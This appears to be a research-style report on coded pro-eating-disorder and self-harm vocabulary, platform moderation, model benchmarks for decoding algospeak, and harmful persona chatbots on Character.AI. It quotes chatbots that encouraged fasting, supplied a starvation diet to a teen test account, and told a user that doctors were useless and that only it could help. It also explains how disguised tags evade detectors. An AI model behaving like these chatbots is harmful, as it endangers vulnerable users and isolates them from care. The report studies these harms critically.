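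A description that mentions recovery doesn't guarantee a helpful video. *Blurring the Boundaries* discusses an earlier analysis of 150 TikTok posts tagged as eating-disorder recovery. Videos that showed a person's "transformation" often began with images much like thinspiration before turning to recovery. A system that read only the words would classify these videos as supportive, and a viewer who wanted the opening images could find them under an ordinary tag. Disguised tags can also lead to harmless videos, so whether a tag is disguised is a poor guide to what needs moderating.

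### TikTok blocks "SkinnyTok"

In 2025 TikTok restricted the hashtag "SkinnyTok", much as Instagram had restricted hashtags in 2012. The review *TikTok and Eating Disorders* reports that many kinds of harmful content had by then moved to TikTok from Instagram and Facebook. "SkinnyTok" was popular on videos about extreme thinness and rapid weight loss, and it was hardly a code because its meaning was easy to guess.

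The pressure came mainly from France. Engadget's *TikTok now blocks search results for #SkinnyTok* reported that Clara Chappaz, the French digital minister, had campaigned against the hashtag with French and EU regulators since April. She and other French officials travelled to Dublin to meet TikTok's safety team. According to CADE's *TikTok bans ‘SkinnyTok’ hashtag worldwide*, nobody from the European Commission took part, although the Commission supervises the largest platforms under EU law.

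On 3 June TikTok said that it had blocked search results for #SkinnyTok because the tag had "become linked to unhealthy weight loss content". The Star's *TikTok bans #SkinnyTok after European regulators raise concerns* (2025) noted that TikTok did not say when it had done so. A search for the tag now returned no videos and pointed the user to sources of help. Instagram had used these two measures on different tags in 2012, whereas TikTok applied both to one. Chappaz called the block a "first collective victory". The Washington Times (2025) reported that some critics dismissed it as "digital whack-a-mole".

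As had happened before, a misspelled version of the tag soon replaced it, according to the Marie Claire opinion piece *TikTok Banned SkinnyTok*. Three weeks after TikTok's statement, Michigan Public's *TikTok bans #SkinnyTok. But content promoting unhealthy eating persists* (2025) found that many people on TikTok and elsewhere were still promoting the same habits.

Much of this material needed no code. The Marie Claire piece quotes an influencer's venture, launched a week before the ban, that presented thinness as a matter of discipline and structure and expressly denied any disorder. Shearing's *Skinnytok might have been banned, but we’re still being served ‘wellness content’*, in The Independent, describes a creator who had become known through the hashtag and was now telling viewers that being thin was a form of wealth. To catch such videos, a word list would have to block "discipline"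 or "wellness", which would also block an enormous number of harmless videos.

These reports show that some of the material survived the block, but not how much, because none of them compares the number of videos or views before and after. As with Instagram's bans, the block may have turned away many casual searchers, and journalists looking for surviving examples would find them whether or not it did.

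A year later, *SkinnyTok* (2026), an article in Austria's Kurier, reported that the trend was still spreading and that Instagram had put a warning about an extremely thin body type on an influencer's photograph. Instagram was responding to the picture, so changing a hashtag would not have avoided the warning. But a warning based on someone's body can also be applied to a person who is naturally thin, or who is ill and not promoting anything, and a single case doesn't show how often Instagram gets this right.

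Regulators have also begun to examine how platforms are designed. In February 2026 the European Commission made a preliminary finding that TikTok had not properly assessed how its addictive design could harm users' physical and mental wellbeing, according to Amnesty International's *European Commission must urgently enforce landmark law to stop TikTok’s addictive harms* (2026). The finding concerns features that keep people scrolling and is not specific to eating disorders, but changes to those features could affect how much pro-eating-disorder and self-harm material people see, whatever words are attached to it.

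A recent test shows why TikTok's recommendations might matter more than another blocked tag. The Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group, set up six TikTok accounts as invented 13-year-old boys. The researchers paused on and liked videos about appearance, fitness and muscle, scrolled for two hours, and analysed 6,781 recommended posts (Faisal, 2026, *TikTok Pushed Looksmaxxing and Self-Harm Videos*). By the second hour, one in four recommended posts broke TikTok's own rules, according to the Center's *Protect Kids from Online Harm*. These posts included extreme diets and self-harm. When the researchers simulated worsening body anxiety, recommendations about suicide and self-harm rose 19-fold.

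These figures come from only six accounts, and the group published them while campaigning for new legislation. If there were only a handful of videos to begin with, the total could still be small after a 19-fold rise. But the researchers steered the feed by pausing on videos and liking them, and a boy who did the same would not have needed to know any of the communities' words.

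## How well do language models understand the codes?

Nobody seems to have published a test of how well current language models decode the vocabulary of pro-eating-disorder or self-harm communities. Existing tests cover political code words, TikTok algospeak, children's slang and the jargon of extremist forums. These tests are still useful because respellings and borrowed everyday words work much the same way whatever the subject, but the scores may not apply to these communities' vocabulary. The scores also become outdated quickly, and most are for models that companies have since replaced.

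### Political code words and algospeak

A dog whistle is a phrase that sounds ordinary to most people but has a second, often hostile, meaning for a particular group. In *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023) compiled a glossary of 340 dog whistles, most of them from American politics, and used it to test GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. They asked the model about 480 forms of the terms, using 12 differently worded prompts for each, and the first author checked all 5,760 answers by hand.

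GPT-3's answers depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. It gave a term's hidden meaning in 8.5% of answers when the prompt didn't hint that there was one, and in 54.3% when the prompt explained what a dog whistle is and asked what the term "secretly" meant. At least one prompt worked for 80.3% of the terms, so GPT-3 had often learned the hidden meaning in training but didn't give it without a hint. This matters for moderation because ordinary posts aren't marked in advance as containing a code.

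GPT-3 also did better on phrases from formal politics (56.0%) than on online ones (29.4%), possibly because articles had explained the political phrases many times. It was weakest on transphobic dog whistles. Mendelsohn and colleagues point out that these are often emoji and tend to appear in screen names and profiles, so the training text may have included fewer examples of them. Gerrard found pro-ED terms in profiles too, so examples of those could also be scarce in training text.

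*Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (Kruk, Marchini and colleagues, 2024) tested four models on noticing a dog whistle, picking out the words and defining them. Half of the 100 test sentences contained a dog whistle. GPT-4 was right 85.0% of the time about whether a sentence contained one, but only 54.6% of the time when it also had to define it. The second figure overstates how well GPT-4 defines dog whistles, because half of the sentences had none to define. Its F1, a score that combines precision and recall, fell from 85.7 to 37.1. Google's Gemini did best at defining, with 73.5% once the prompt included a few worked examples.

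The 62 crowd workers who took the same test scored 66.8% on noticing and 47.3% on defining, so the models did better than the general public. This is weak evidence of how the models compare with people who use the words.

Fillies and Paschke (2024), in *Simple LLM based Approach to Counter Algospeak*, gave GPT-4 the substitute words and emoji from the 2022 interviews with TikTok creators. GPT-4 correctly decoded 79.4% of them, which works out to 54 of 68. The researchers then retried the 14 misses with an example sentence for each, and GPT-4 decoded 13 more, raising the total to 98.5%.

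GPT-4 correctly interpreted all 17 respellings that produced a nonsense word and all five abbreviations, which presumably included the ones for eating disorder and self-harm on the creators' list. It also correctly interpreted a phrase that sounds like "commit suicide". When a respelling produced another real word, such as "corn" for "porn", it got three out of five right. Its accuracy on emoji was also about 60%. It interpreted "le dollar bean", which creators use for "lesbian", as the Lebanese pound.

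The test conditions favored GPT-4. The researchers told it in the prompts what kind of change to look for, such as a similar sound, and reworded the prompts until they worked for more than half of the terms of each kind. They then reported the scores on the same terms. The press had also been writing about these words since 2022, so GPT-4 may have learned some of them from articles that explained them.

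### Children's slang and extremist forums

In *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language*, Mehta and Giunchiglia (2025) compared four language models with 24 children aged 11 to 14, 18 parents and 12 professional moderators. The test covered 100 expressions used by children born since 2010 on games, social media and video sites. The tasks were to explain each expression, say how its meaning changed between platforms, and recognise when it could be harmful.

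| Score (%) | Children aged 11 to 14 | Parents | Moderators | GPT-4 | Claude | Gemini | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic meaning | 98.0 | 68.0 | 72.0 | 64.2 | 68.1 | 62.4 | 58.3 |
| Changes with context | 96.0 | 42.0 | 45.0 | 52.3 | 56.2 | 48.7 | 42.1 |
| Possible harm | 92.0 | 35.0 | 38.0 | 38.4 | 42.3 | 36.2 | 32.5 |

The models did about as well as the adults. The children did better partly because the researchers graded the models against interpretations that children of this age had approved. But that doesn't easily explain a gap of about 50 points on possible harm.

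Most of the harmful uses in this study were bullying and harassment. One acronym that once had a harmless meaning is now used to tell someone to kill themselves. For acronyms whose meaning had shifted in this way, moderators identified the current use 28% of the time and the models 32%. These results concern abuse aimed at other people, so they are weak evidence of how well models understand the words people use for their own self-harm.

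*IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) offers a closer parallel to pro-ED vocabulary. It studied words developed within two closed-off groups, the misogynist forum Incels and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. Llama 3.3, an openly available model from Meta, defined 300 words from each forum under four conditions, and doctoral researchers who study these groups graded the definitions.

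Llama 3.3 correctly defined 44.7% of the words from the Incels forum when given only an explanation of what in-group language is. It defined 90.3% correctly when given ten posts that used the word and full instructions that named the forum and its ideology. The posts accounted for much of that gain. On Stormfront, it reached 73.5% with ten posts, hardly better than with one. Stormfront uses more acronyms and symbols, and ten posts can show a reader that an acronym is a friendly sign-off without revealing what the letters stand for.

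Context can also mislead. For one word with both an ordinary and a hateful meaning, all ten posts happened to use the ordinary one. The paper opens with an example in which Llama 3.3 took a slang word for suicide to mean forming a romantic relationship. This shows that a model can replace a reference to suicide with something cheerful without any sign of doubt. But the researchers chose the example to illustrate the problem, so we can't use it to estimate how often such mistakes happen.

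Somewhat newer models still had trouble telling whether a text was coded. Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *“Newspaper Eat” Means “Not Tasty”*, collected Chinese-language reviews of restaurants and other places from Google Maps, some of which hide a complaint behind similar-sounding words. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 found 79% to 92% of the coded reviews, but 23% to 33% of the reviews they flagged contained no code.

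### How far can a writer go before readers are lost?

When a writer disguises a message, each change that makes it harder for software to catch also makes it harder for people to read. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) tried to measure this trade-off in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*.

They wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation, each 10 to 15 words long, such as one claiming that wearing a mask starves the brain of oxygen. They checked that OpenAI's GPT-4o recognised every sentence as misinformation, and had it pick out the six words in each that mattered most to its classification. A researcher then made five versions of each sentence, altering from one to five of those words, starting with the most important. Repeating this for seven kinds of change gave 700 items.

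Seven models did two tasks with these items. In the detection task, the model had to classify the sentence as containing misinformation or not. In the understanding task, it had to restore each altered word, and the answer counted as correct only if it matched the original almost exactly.

The researchers expected both scores to follow a logistic curve, which stays high at first, drops steeply and then levels off near zero. For understanding, the formula is

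share who understand = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − m)))

where d is the amount of alteration, k sets how steep the drop is, and m is the midpoint. When d equals m, the exponent is zero, e^0 is 1, and the share is exactly one half.

Fillies and colleagues call the point at which most of a group can no longer follow most of what is said the "majority understandable modulation" point. Up to this point the writing is algospeak, which a broad audience can still read. Beyond it, the writing becomes what they call coded language, readable only to people who already know the code. (They also use the name for the point where most models stop detecting the misinformation, so it's safer to talk about separate thresholds for understanding and detection.)

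In this model, messages reach the most readers at the level of alteration where the share of readers who understand, multiplied by the share of messages that escape detection, is highest. Suppose that with light changes 90% of readers understand and 10% of messages escape, so the product is 9%. With moderate changes, both shares might be 60%, for a product of 36%. With heavy changes almost every message escapes, but if only 10% of readers understand, the product is below 10%.

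The threshold is the estimated number of altered words at which a model's score falls to one half. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the newer models tested, it depends heavily on the kind of change.

| Kind of change | Understanding | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Respelling that makes a nonsense word | above 5 | above 5 |
| Respelling that makes another real word | above 5 | 3.3 |
| Similar sound | above 5 | above 5 |
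| Abbreviation | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Emoji | 2.7 | above 5 |
| Paraphrase | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| Unrelated code word | 1.0 | 1.7 |

### Why "thyghgapp" is easier than "#blithe"

Claude restored most respelled words even when five words in a sentence had been changed, but its success rate fell to about half with a single code word. The other models also did poorly on code words, with understanding thresholds between 0.5 and 1.2.

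A respelled word such as "thyghgapp" keeps most of its letters or its sound. Many of the changes are also conventional, such as "3" for "e", and appear thousands of times in training text, so a model can often work out a respelling it has never seen. A code word such as "#blithe" keeps nothing of the original, so the model must either have already learned its coded meaning or guess it from the rest of the sentence.

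A respelling that makes another real word falls in between, because the new word has its own meaning. Claude could restore these words when asked, but it began to miss the misinformation after about three of them. GPT-4o and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast showed the same pattern. The models could apparently decode the words but didn't do so when asked only to judge the sentence. Self-harm tags such as "#cat" are also respellings that make real words, so a moderation system might do better if it first asked the model whether any word looked out of place.

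The pattern is less clear for the weaker models. The estimates for some of them suggest that they struggled to restore even respelled words, but the curves often fit badly. For GPT-4o and Grok, the fitted threshold for nonsense respellings is a negative number of words, which is impossible. The understanding thresholds for the Mistral and Qwen models are identical to four decimal places for five of the seven kinds of change. This could happen if both models failed almost every item in the same way, perhaps by answering in the wrong format, in which case the thresholds would be poor evidence of what they understood.

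### Flagging a sentence without decoding it

With code words, paraphrases and emoji, all seven models kept flagging sentences after they could no longer recover the original words. If "brain" in the sentence about masks is replaced with a word that makes no sense there, a model may be unable to recover it, but the rest of the sentence is still about a mask depriving something of oxygen, which is enough for the model to recognise a familiar false claim.

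A moderator can detect a worrying post without decoding its tags. Someone who had never seen "#blithe" could still worry about a post whose writer said they had relapsed and hated themselves. But if the post contained only a picture and the tag, the moderator would have no other sign that something was wrong.

Fillies and colleagues suggest that models may also react to how strange the text looks. The experiment can't rule this out, because all 700 items were misinformation. A model that labeled every odd-looking sentence as misinformation would have had a perfect detection score. In practice, that would be harmful, because many people on TikTok disguise words in posts about recovery. A better test would include true statements with the same alterations.

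The understanding task is also harder than detection. Detection needs only a yes or no, while in the understanding task a synonym counts as wrong even if it preserves the meaning. Some of the gap between the thresholds therefore comes from the scoring.

The study's other limits make its exact numbers unsafe to reuse. It covers one topic, in English, with 20 original sentences that the researchers altered themselves. The paper gives GPT-4o-mini's detection threshold for code words as 2.7 in one place and 3.7 in another. Models stood in for both the audience and the moderator, and no human readers took part, so the study didn't measure what most people can understand.

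### What members know moves the curve

Because of that double role, Claude's thresholds imply that a writer who used code words would become unintelligible to the readers before escaping the detector, so there would be no point in using them. We should expect this when the readers know only what the detector knows, since code words are useful when the readers know more.

Fillies and colleagues' theory uses the psychologist Herbert Clark's idea of common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that people in a conversation share. In the theory, readers with more common ground can understand more heavily altered messages, which moves the midpoint of the understanding curve to the right.

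In an invented example, a message has two coded words and the steepness is 1.5. If the midpoint is 1 for outsiders, such as parents, and 4 for community members, then by the formula 18% of outsiders and 95% of members understand the message. A detector built on public text starts out with an understanding closer to that of outsiders.

The study never varied how much its readers knew, so it did not test this, but other results fit the idea. Children understood far more of their own slang than their parents did, and Llama 3.3 could define about twice as many words from the Incels forum when given full instructions and ten forum posts. Example posts seem to give a model some of the knowledge that members pick up by taking part.

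They can't supply everything a member may know, such as that a tag began as a joke or that a particular poster uses a word sarcastically. Pro-ED and self-harm groups also include people at different stages, so a newcomer's curve will differ from a long-time member's. Such a community has no single majority point, and a figure from COVID-19 sentences can't be used as a substitute.

### What tests on newer models add

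Two tests from autumn 2026 cover more recent models, but they use ordinary new Korean words. In *KoNeoBench*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to define 1,785 words from news articles. The best model, GPT-5.4, averaged 7.5 out of 10 when given only the word and 8.7 when also given an example of its use. Scores were lower for more recent words, but the drop was smaller when the models were given examples. Another language model marked the definitions and gave slightly higher scores than a human expert did.

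In *KoAGE*, Kim, Jeon and Lee (2026) tested 21 models on words from a wider range of sources, including chat and video comments. They split the words into those that appeared before each model's training text ended and those that appeared afterwards. GPT-5.6 correctly defined 57.5% of the older words and 19.5% of the newer ones. With one sentence of context, it defined 70.0% and 41.5% correctly. Claude Sonnet 5 scored about the same on newer words in context, at 41.8%.

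Even among words from the last year of their training data, the five models the researchers followed year by year could define only 13% to 30%, probably because few people had written about those words yet. Web search helped but did not fully solve the problem. Everyday slang was harder for the models than official terms, partly because it contains more abbreviations and blends.

The models were much better at choosing the right new word to fill a gap in a sentence than at defining new words. For words newer than their training data, the commercial models averaged 83.3% on the gap-filling task but could define only 11.1% on their own. It is much easier to place a word roughly than to define it, which may be another reason why models can flag text they can't decode.

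Both Korean tests leave out old words with new meanings, because it is hard to say when a new meaning began. Lee and colleagues also exclude expressions specific to one group. Words like "#cat" are difficult because they have both features. According to *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos*, pro-ED users take over innocent words because a platform can't block them without also blocking everyone else who uses them, so a test that omits such words misses some of the most important cases.

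*Food Noise & False Safety* (2026) examines how three smaller models from 2024 reply to eating-disorder queries. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros, 2026) studies how models internally represent self-harm posts. Neither paper measures whether a model can define a code word.

Judging by the tests on other subjects, a current model can probably explain "thinspo" and read most simple respellings. It is more likely to miss a recent code, or an everyday word with a hidden meaning, unless the surrounding text makes the meaning clear. Researchers could check this educated guess fairly easily by asking current models about each term alone, then with one post, then with several. The test should include innocent uses of the same words, and people who know the communities should grade the answers.

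"Thyghgapp" appears in the title of a well-known 2016 paper, so a model may recognise it only because the paper was in its training data. To find out whether models understand current codes, researchers would need to test words that nobody has explained in print, and keep those words out of the published results.

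## What happens when a chatbot speaks a community's language back to its users?

Members of pro-ED and self-harm communities have made persona chatbots that talk to them much as another member would. The fullest account of these chatbots is *Character Flaws*, published in 2025 by Graphika, a company that maps networks of social media accounts. Its analysts searched five of the most visited sites for creating and sharing chatbot characters, looking for personas of this kind that were active on 31 January 2025, and chatted with some of them.

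The analysts also used Graphika's map of X accounts that share an interest in eating disorders or self-harm. Graphika had found the accounts by searching X for key terms, then grouped them by whom they followed. Using the map, the analysts found posts and links about making chatbots. They concluded that the network had existed long before language models became popular, and that its members took up persona chatbots early. Most of the discussion was on X and Tumblr, mainly about Character.AI, a site where anyone can create a character for others to chat with.

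### Buddies, coaches and role-play

Some of the characters approve of whatever the user does. Users call them "buddies", borrowing the pro-ana word for a human companion. When an analyst claimed to be fasting, one buddy replied "omg sameee twinning!" It also offered to send meanspo whenever the analyst was about to overeat.

Coaches give orders and insults instead. One opened the chat by calling the analyst useless. Other characters specialise in meanspo, often posing as a K-pop star or a thin woman who bullies the user. Graphika found that eating-disorder communities discussed the harsh characters more than the approving ones.

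Role-play characters make the eating disorder or self-injury part of a story. One, a "toxic boyfriend," urged the user not to eat as part of a romance. Most of what Graphika reports about self-harm involves role-play characters. Some began with a scene in which they and the user injured themselves together, while others talked about their own self-harm without at first encouraging the user to do the same.

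Graphika gives no total for these characters. The figure of 10,000 chatbots in news coverage such as CyberScoop's *Anorexia coaches, self-harm buddies and sexualized minors* refers to a different category in the same report. The map also does not show how many of its accounts had ever used a chatbot. Graphika sells monitoring of such material, so it has a reason to present the problem as serious, but the conversations it quotes are good evidence that these characters existed and were easy to use.

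The source of the characters' vocabulary is less clear. Graphika writes that the communities "trained" them, but according to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) in its lawsuit against the company, a creator on Character.AI supplies a description and some sample dialogue. A character that uses a community's term correctly may have got it from its creator or from the underlying model's pretraining. These conversations are therefore weak evidence of how well the models understood the codes by themselves.

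### A test account aged 16

In late 2024, the news site Futurism investigated Character.AI using an account with its age set to 16, and found eating-disorder characters through simple keyword searches. One was a coach whose name was a respelling of "ana", and its first message included "I am here to make you skinny." The reporters gave it a height and weight in the healthy range and a goal weight that was dangerously low. It encouraged them, then recommended a diet that Futurism called "basically starvation". A second character agreed that a healthy body mass index was too high.

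Members could tell what the coach character was for from its respelled name, but its harmful advice was in plain English. Apart from the name, a reader who knew none of the community's words would have understood every line that Futurism quotes. Graphika's analysts also found it easy to get coach-style language from general-purpose chatbots.

Another character was a virtual boyfriend described as specialising in supporting people with eating disorders. When the reporters mentioned calling a helpline, it replied that it was "the only one who can help you". It later said that doctors know nothing about eating disorders. Although no group was involved, the chatbot dismissed outsiders' advice in much the same way as pro-ana groups do.

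This may not have been an isolated case. Consumer Federation of America's *New Report Highlights Mental Health, Privacy Risks of AI Therapy Chatbots* (2026) describes a test of five "therapist" characters on Character.AI, several of which encouraged negative attitudes towards medical professionals. The test concerned mental health in general, not eating disorders.

### What Character.AI changed

Character.AI's terms already banned content that glorified self-harm, including eating disorders. The company promised Futurism that it would review the characters the reporters had listed. It said users created hundreds of thousands of characters every day, and that it moderated them with the help of user reports and blocklists, which it kept expanding. It then removed some of the listed characters and left others online.

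A blocklist catches only the words on it, so a respelled name can get past it, as "thyghgapp" got past Instagram's restrictions. But some of the characters that stayed up had plain words such as "skinny" in their names or greetings, so coded spellings can't explain every moderation failure. Daniel Siegel, who co-wrote the Graphika report, told CyberScoop that many of these companies are small startups still working out how to handle abuse. That is a weaker excuse for Character.AI, since Futurism reported that Google had put $2.7 billion into it that year.

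A year later, the company made a much bigger change. It announced on 29 October 2025 that users under 18 would lose open-ended chats with its characters by 25 November (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). The company was facing lawsuits, including one by the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with a character. Until the deadline, the company limited how many hours a day teenagers could chat. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, lists the rule in its guide to the site.

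The company's explanation included questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Blocking particular words or chatbot characters isn't enough if a long, intimate conversation can be harmful in itself.

Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that child-safety advocates praised the company's announcement of an age limit, but that it also raised questions about how the company would verify ages. Kentucky's Attorney General alleges that children can easily get around the checks. The state also objects to "Stories", a feature that still lets under-18s set up scenes between characters. Even if the age checks worked perfectly, the rule would not protect adults with eating disorders.

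Character.AI may shut down before anyone can learn how well the rule works. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company announced on 12 October that it had filed for bankruptcy and was seeking a buyer. The site was still running, but the company planned to wind it down if no suitable bid arrived. Brinsa reports in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that by the end of November there was an opening bid of $10 million for a package that included the app and its users' chats. Some of those chats presumably contain things about an eating disorder or self-harm that the user has told nobody else.

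### Did the characters come back?

About two months after Futurism's report, Graphika found coach and meanspo characters on Character.AI with thousands of chats each. Some may have been new, and others may have survived the first round of removals.

In October 2026, Kentucky released previously blacked-out passages from its lawsuit, describing chats from 2025. Horwitz (2026), in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*, reported that one chatbot insulted a user who was unhappy with their appearance and urged them to starve, and that another encouraged someone who was thinking about self-harm. These are allegations, and Horwitz notes that the circumstances of the chats are unclear. The chats may also all predate the rule for under-18s.

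A reporter then tried to get similar replies from the site and couldn't (Oberoi, 2026, *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*). The result is mildly encouraging, but it comes from one person's informal test of a site that had more than 100 million characters in August 2025, according to a figure Kentucky cites.

A 2026 check by Futurism was less encouraging. Simple keyword searches again turned up characters the site was supposed to keep out, this time based on mass murderers. That finding concerns violence, but a site that misses characters this easy to find could well miss eating-disorder coaches too. Nobody appears to have repeated the 2024 search for eating-disorder characters since the rule for minors took effect, so it is unclear whether they are still on the site.

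### What fluency adds

Pro-ED communities offered companionship, images to admire and insults on request long before their members had chatbots. A chatbot character that speaks the community's language could make this worse in several ways, but for most of them the evidence covers only what the chatbot wrote, not how it affected users.

When someone on a forum uses the community's vocabulary, it is some evidence of shared experience. Graphika observed chatbot characters that used the vocabulary and claimed to have the same illness, but their words aren't evidence of experience, since the character that answered "sameee" has never eaten or fasted. Users seem likely to trust the characters more because of this language, though that is an inference, and people mostly know they are talking to software. The chatbot company said in 2024 that every chat carried a reminder that the character wasn't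 a real person.

A chatbot can also explain terms to newcomers, who would otherwise have to find a post that defines them. Graphika observed one buddy giving the eating-disorder community's own definition of a term without extra prompting, and found that some others recognized such terms too. Nobody has observed a newcomer learning the vocabulary this way, and many people who find a buddy will already know the words because they used them to search for it. If newcomers learn the words from chatbots, they could use them to find more material on social media, though a worried parent could get the same explanation.

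Chatbots answer at any hour, but the bigger difference from forums is probably that a chatbot always replies, and its reply is about the user's own body and plans. A forum post at three in the morning may get no reply. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, told CyberScoop that people once had to sit at a computer to see this content and now have it around the clock, though phones had already given forum users that access.

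Kendrin Sonneville, who researches eating-disorder prevention at the University of Michigan, made a similar point to Futurism, saying that the "dose" seems very high because the conversation is continuous and tailored to the user. Sonneville's concern is based on research showing that older kinds of pro-ana material increase the risk of disordered eating. Applying that research to chatbots is a reasonable inference, but Sonneville acknowledged that the effects of pro-ana chatbots were not yet well studied.

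A chatbot's fluency may also spare users an explanation that would have helped them. A friend or doctor who doesn't know a code word has to ask what it means. The speaker then has to put it plainly, and either of them might notice that something is wrong. A chatbot that knows the word doesn't need to ask. This argument is entirely inference, and the opposite could be true. Someone who is tired of explaining may tell a doctor nothing but open up to a chatbot that already understands. Koustuv Saha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told CyberScoop that users often experience chatbots as free of judgement, which can make them more honest about sensitive subjects.

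The absence of other community members from a private chat may matter more than any of this. Graphika notes that insults about fatness are divisive in the eating-disorder community, yet some chatbot characters advertise them. When a forum member posts something cruel, others can object publicly, as two Reddit users did about self-harm slang. In a private chat, nobody else is there to object. We don't know how much other members ever protected each other, and many encouraged the illness, but some also recover, leave, or tell a friend to get help.

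Researchers could test the effect of a chatbot's fluency in the community's vocabulary without exposing anyone to harmful advice. The chatbot could give two groups of people with eating disorders the same recovery information, using the community's vocabulary with one group and ordinary words with the other. The researchers would compare how much people trusted the chatbot, how much they disclosed to it and whether they took up its suggestion to see a doctor. If the fluent version did better on all three, a chatbot that coached people in disordered eating would presumably also be more persuasive if it used the community's vocabulary.

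### Thousands of chats

Reports on these characters usually give the number of chats each one has had. The coach Futurism described had more than 13,900 and the virtual boyfriend more than 2,600, while one of the meanspo characters Graphika described had over 15,000. These counts show that people used the characters, but not how many people did. If the coach's average user started five chats, 13,900 chats would mean about 2,800 users. Reporters and analysts who test a character presumably add to its total. Neither Futurism nor Graphika explains what the site counts as a chat, so a visit that ended after the greeting may count the same as a long conversation.

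Kentucky puts the site's audience at over 20 million users a month. Even if each of the coach's chats came from a different person, those people would make up less than 0.1% of that audience. That small share is only limited reassurance, because there were many similar characters and their users are not a random sample of the site. Sonneville thinks that people who look for them are "probably already at high risk".

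Even a large number of chats can't show an effect on health. A user who closes the window at the first insult and a user who eats less for a week afterwards can each add one chat to the total. To know whether the chatbot harmed the second user, we would also need to know what they would have done without it. They might have eaten normally, or spent the evening on a forum reading much the same insults from people.

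### Companions that help

Graphika's researchers were looking for harmful characters but also found helpful ones. Erin McAweeney, the company's director of intelligence, told Teen Vogue that searches for eating-disorder and self-harm terms also brought up chatbots that "were supporting people, discouraging harmful behaviors, or offering alternatives". The Graphika blog post that quotes her (2025) gives no numbers, so we can't tell whether harmful or helpful characters are more common.

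Graphika thinks role-play characters probably meet the same need for company that draws people to these communities. That is plausible, but members may feel differently about a chatbot than about other people. A character described as supportive may also not act that way, as the virtual boyfriend in Futurism's reporting shows.

Taking away a companion chatbot may carry its own risk. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* reported that one expert was so worried about teenagers losing their chatbots that he or she asked California's health department to warn parents publicly. Character.AI said it had consulted specialists in teen online safety and offered teenagers a list of other forums and mental health resources. The expert's concern isn't evidence that the chatbots had been good for teenagers, since people can be distressed at losing something harmful.

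None of these investigations measured anyone's health. Comparing people who use such characters with people who don't would be misleading, because the users were probably more unwell to begin with. A better study would follow people with eating disorders and, separately, people who self-harm for several months, recording their symptoms, loneliness and how much they used a chatbot. Researchers could then check whether symptoms got worse after heavy use or people turned to the chatbot once they were already getting worse.

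## What happens when a chatbot misses what a user means?

An ordinary chatbot with no harmful persona can still give a harmful answer to someone with an eating disorder. It may fail to recognise a term, recognise the term but miss the risk in what the user has said, or detect the risk and comply anyway.

In an invented example, members of a running club call a long run "visiting Grandma". One member has broken a bone in her foot, and her doctor has told her not to run until it heals. She tells a chatbot that her foot is still in its protective boot and that she is visiting Grandma tonight, and she asks for an hour of music for the visit.

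A model that doesn't recognize the phrase suggests gentle songs for the drive and says it hopes her grandmother is well. A model that recognizes the phrase but doesn't connect the run with the boot makes a playlist of fast songs for running. Another makes the connection and warns her that running could slow the healing, but still gives her the same playlist.

A glossary would help only the model that interpreted "Grandma" as a relative. The model that overlooked the boot needs to make better use of what the user has already told it. The model that gave a warning and then provided the playlist had enough information, so its developer would have to change how it acts on that information.

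The reply alone doesn't always show what went wrong. A fast playlist with no warning could come from a model that missed the danger or from one that detected it and didn't mention it. A tester could resend the message with "going for a long run" in place of the coded phrase. If the reply becomes safer, the model probably didn't recognize the phrase. A model can also reply well without recognizing the phrase, because the boot alone is reason enough to ask about the foot.

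### When the user names the illness

*Food Noise & False Safety* mostly tests whether models notice a risk and act on it, because its prompts contain no code words. The researchers built each prompt from a statement about the user and a request. The statement could be neutral (such as "I want to eat well") or risky (such as "I have anorexia"), and so could the request (such as asking what to eat today or asking for a very restrictive meal plan). They produced 11,712 prompts by varying the illness, the food, the user's gender and the phrasing.

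Of these, 10,896 named an eating disorder outright. The researchers classed only 696 as misleading about who was asking or who the answer was for, and none used slang or altered spellings.

The researchers sent the prompts to Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, which anyone can download. These are old, small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They sent each prompt with no earlier conversation and no system prompt (the standing instructions that a company normally adds to a chat). A clinician who specialises in eating disorders then judged a sample of 268 answers.

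| Answers judged unsafe (%) | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral context, neutral request | 4.3 | 30.4 | 30.4 |
| Neutral context, risky request | 71.4 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Risky context, neutral request | 91.3 | 0 | 43.5 |
| Risky context, risky request | 68.2 | 0 | 39.1 |

The researchers summarise the results as up to about 30% of answers being unsafe for neutral requests, rising to 68.2% in risky contexts. But the 68.2% is Qwen's result when both the context and the request were risky, and its rate was even higher when the context was risky but the request was ordinary. The clinician found no unsafe answers from Gemma in either case. Each percentage is based on only 21 to 23 answers, so one answer changes it by four or five percentage points.

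Gemma got its perfect score mostly by refusing. The clinician judged every full refusal safe, and Gemma refused 38 of the 45 sampled prompts with a risky context. Refusing may be right when someone asks permission to eat a particular food, because an answer can reinforce a habit of checking. But the specialists the team consulted also warned that pointing an isolated person to a factsheet may not be enough.

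Including refusals, 57% of the sampled answers were safe. The paper puts this share at 44.7%, but the counts in its appendix show that 44.7% is the share among answers that gave advice.

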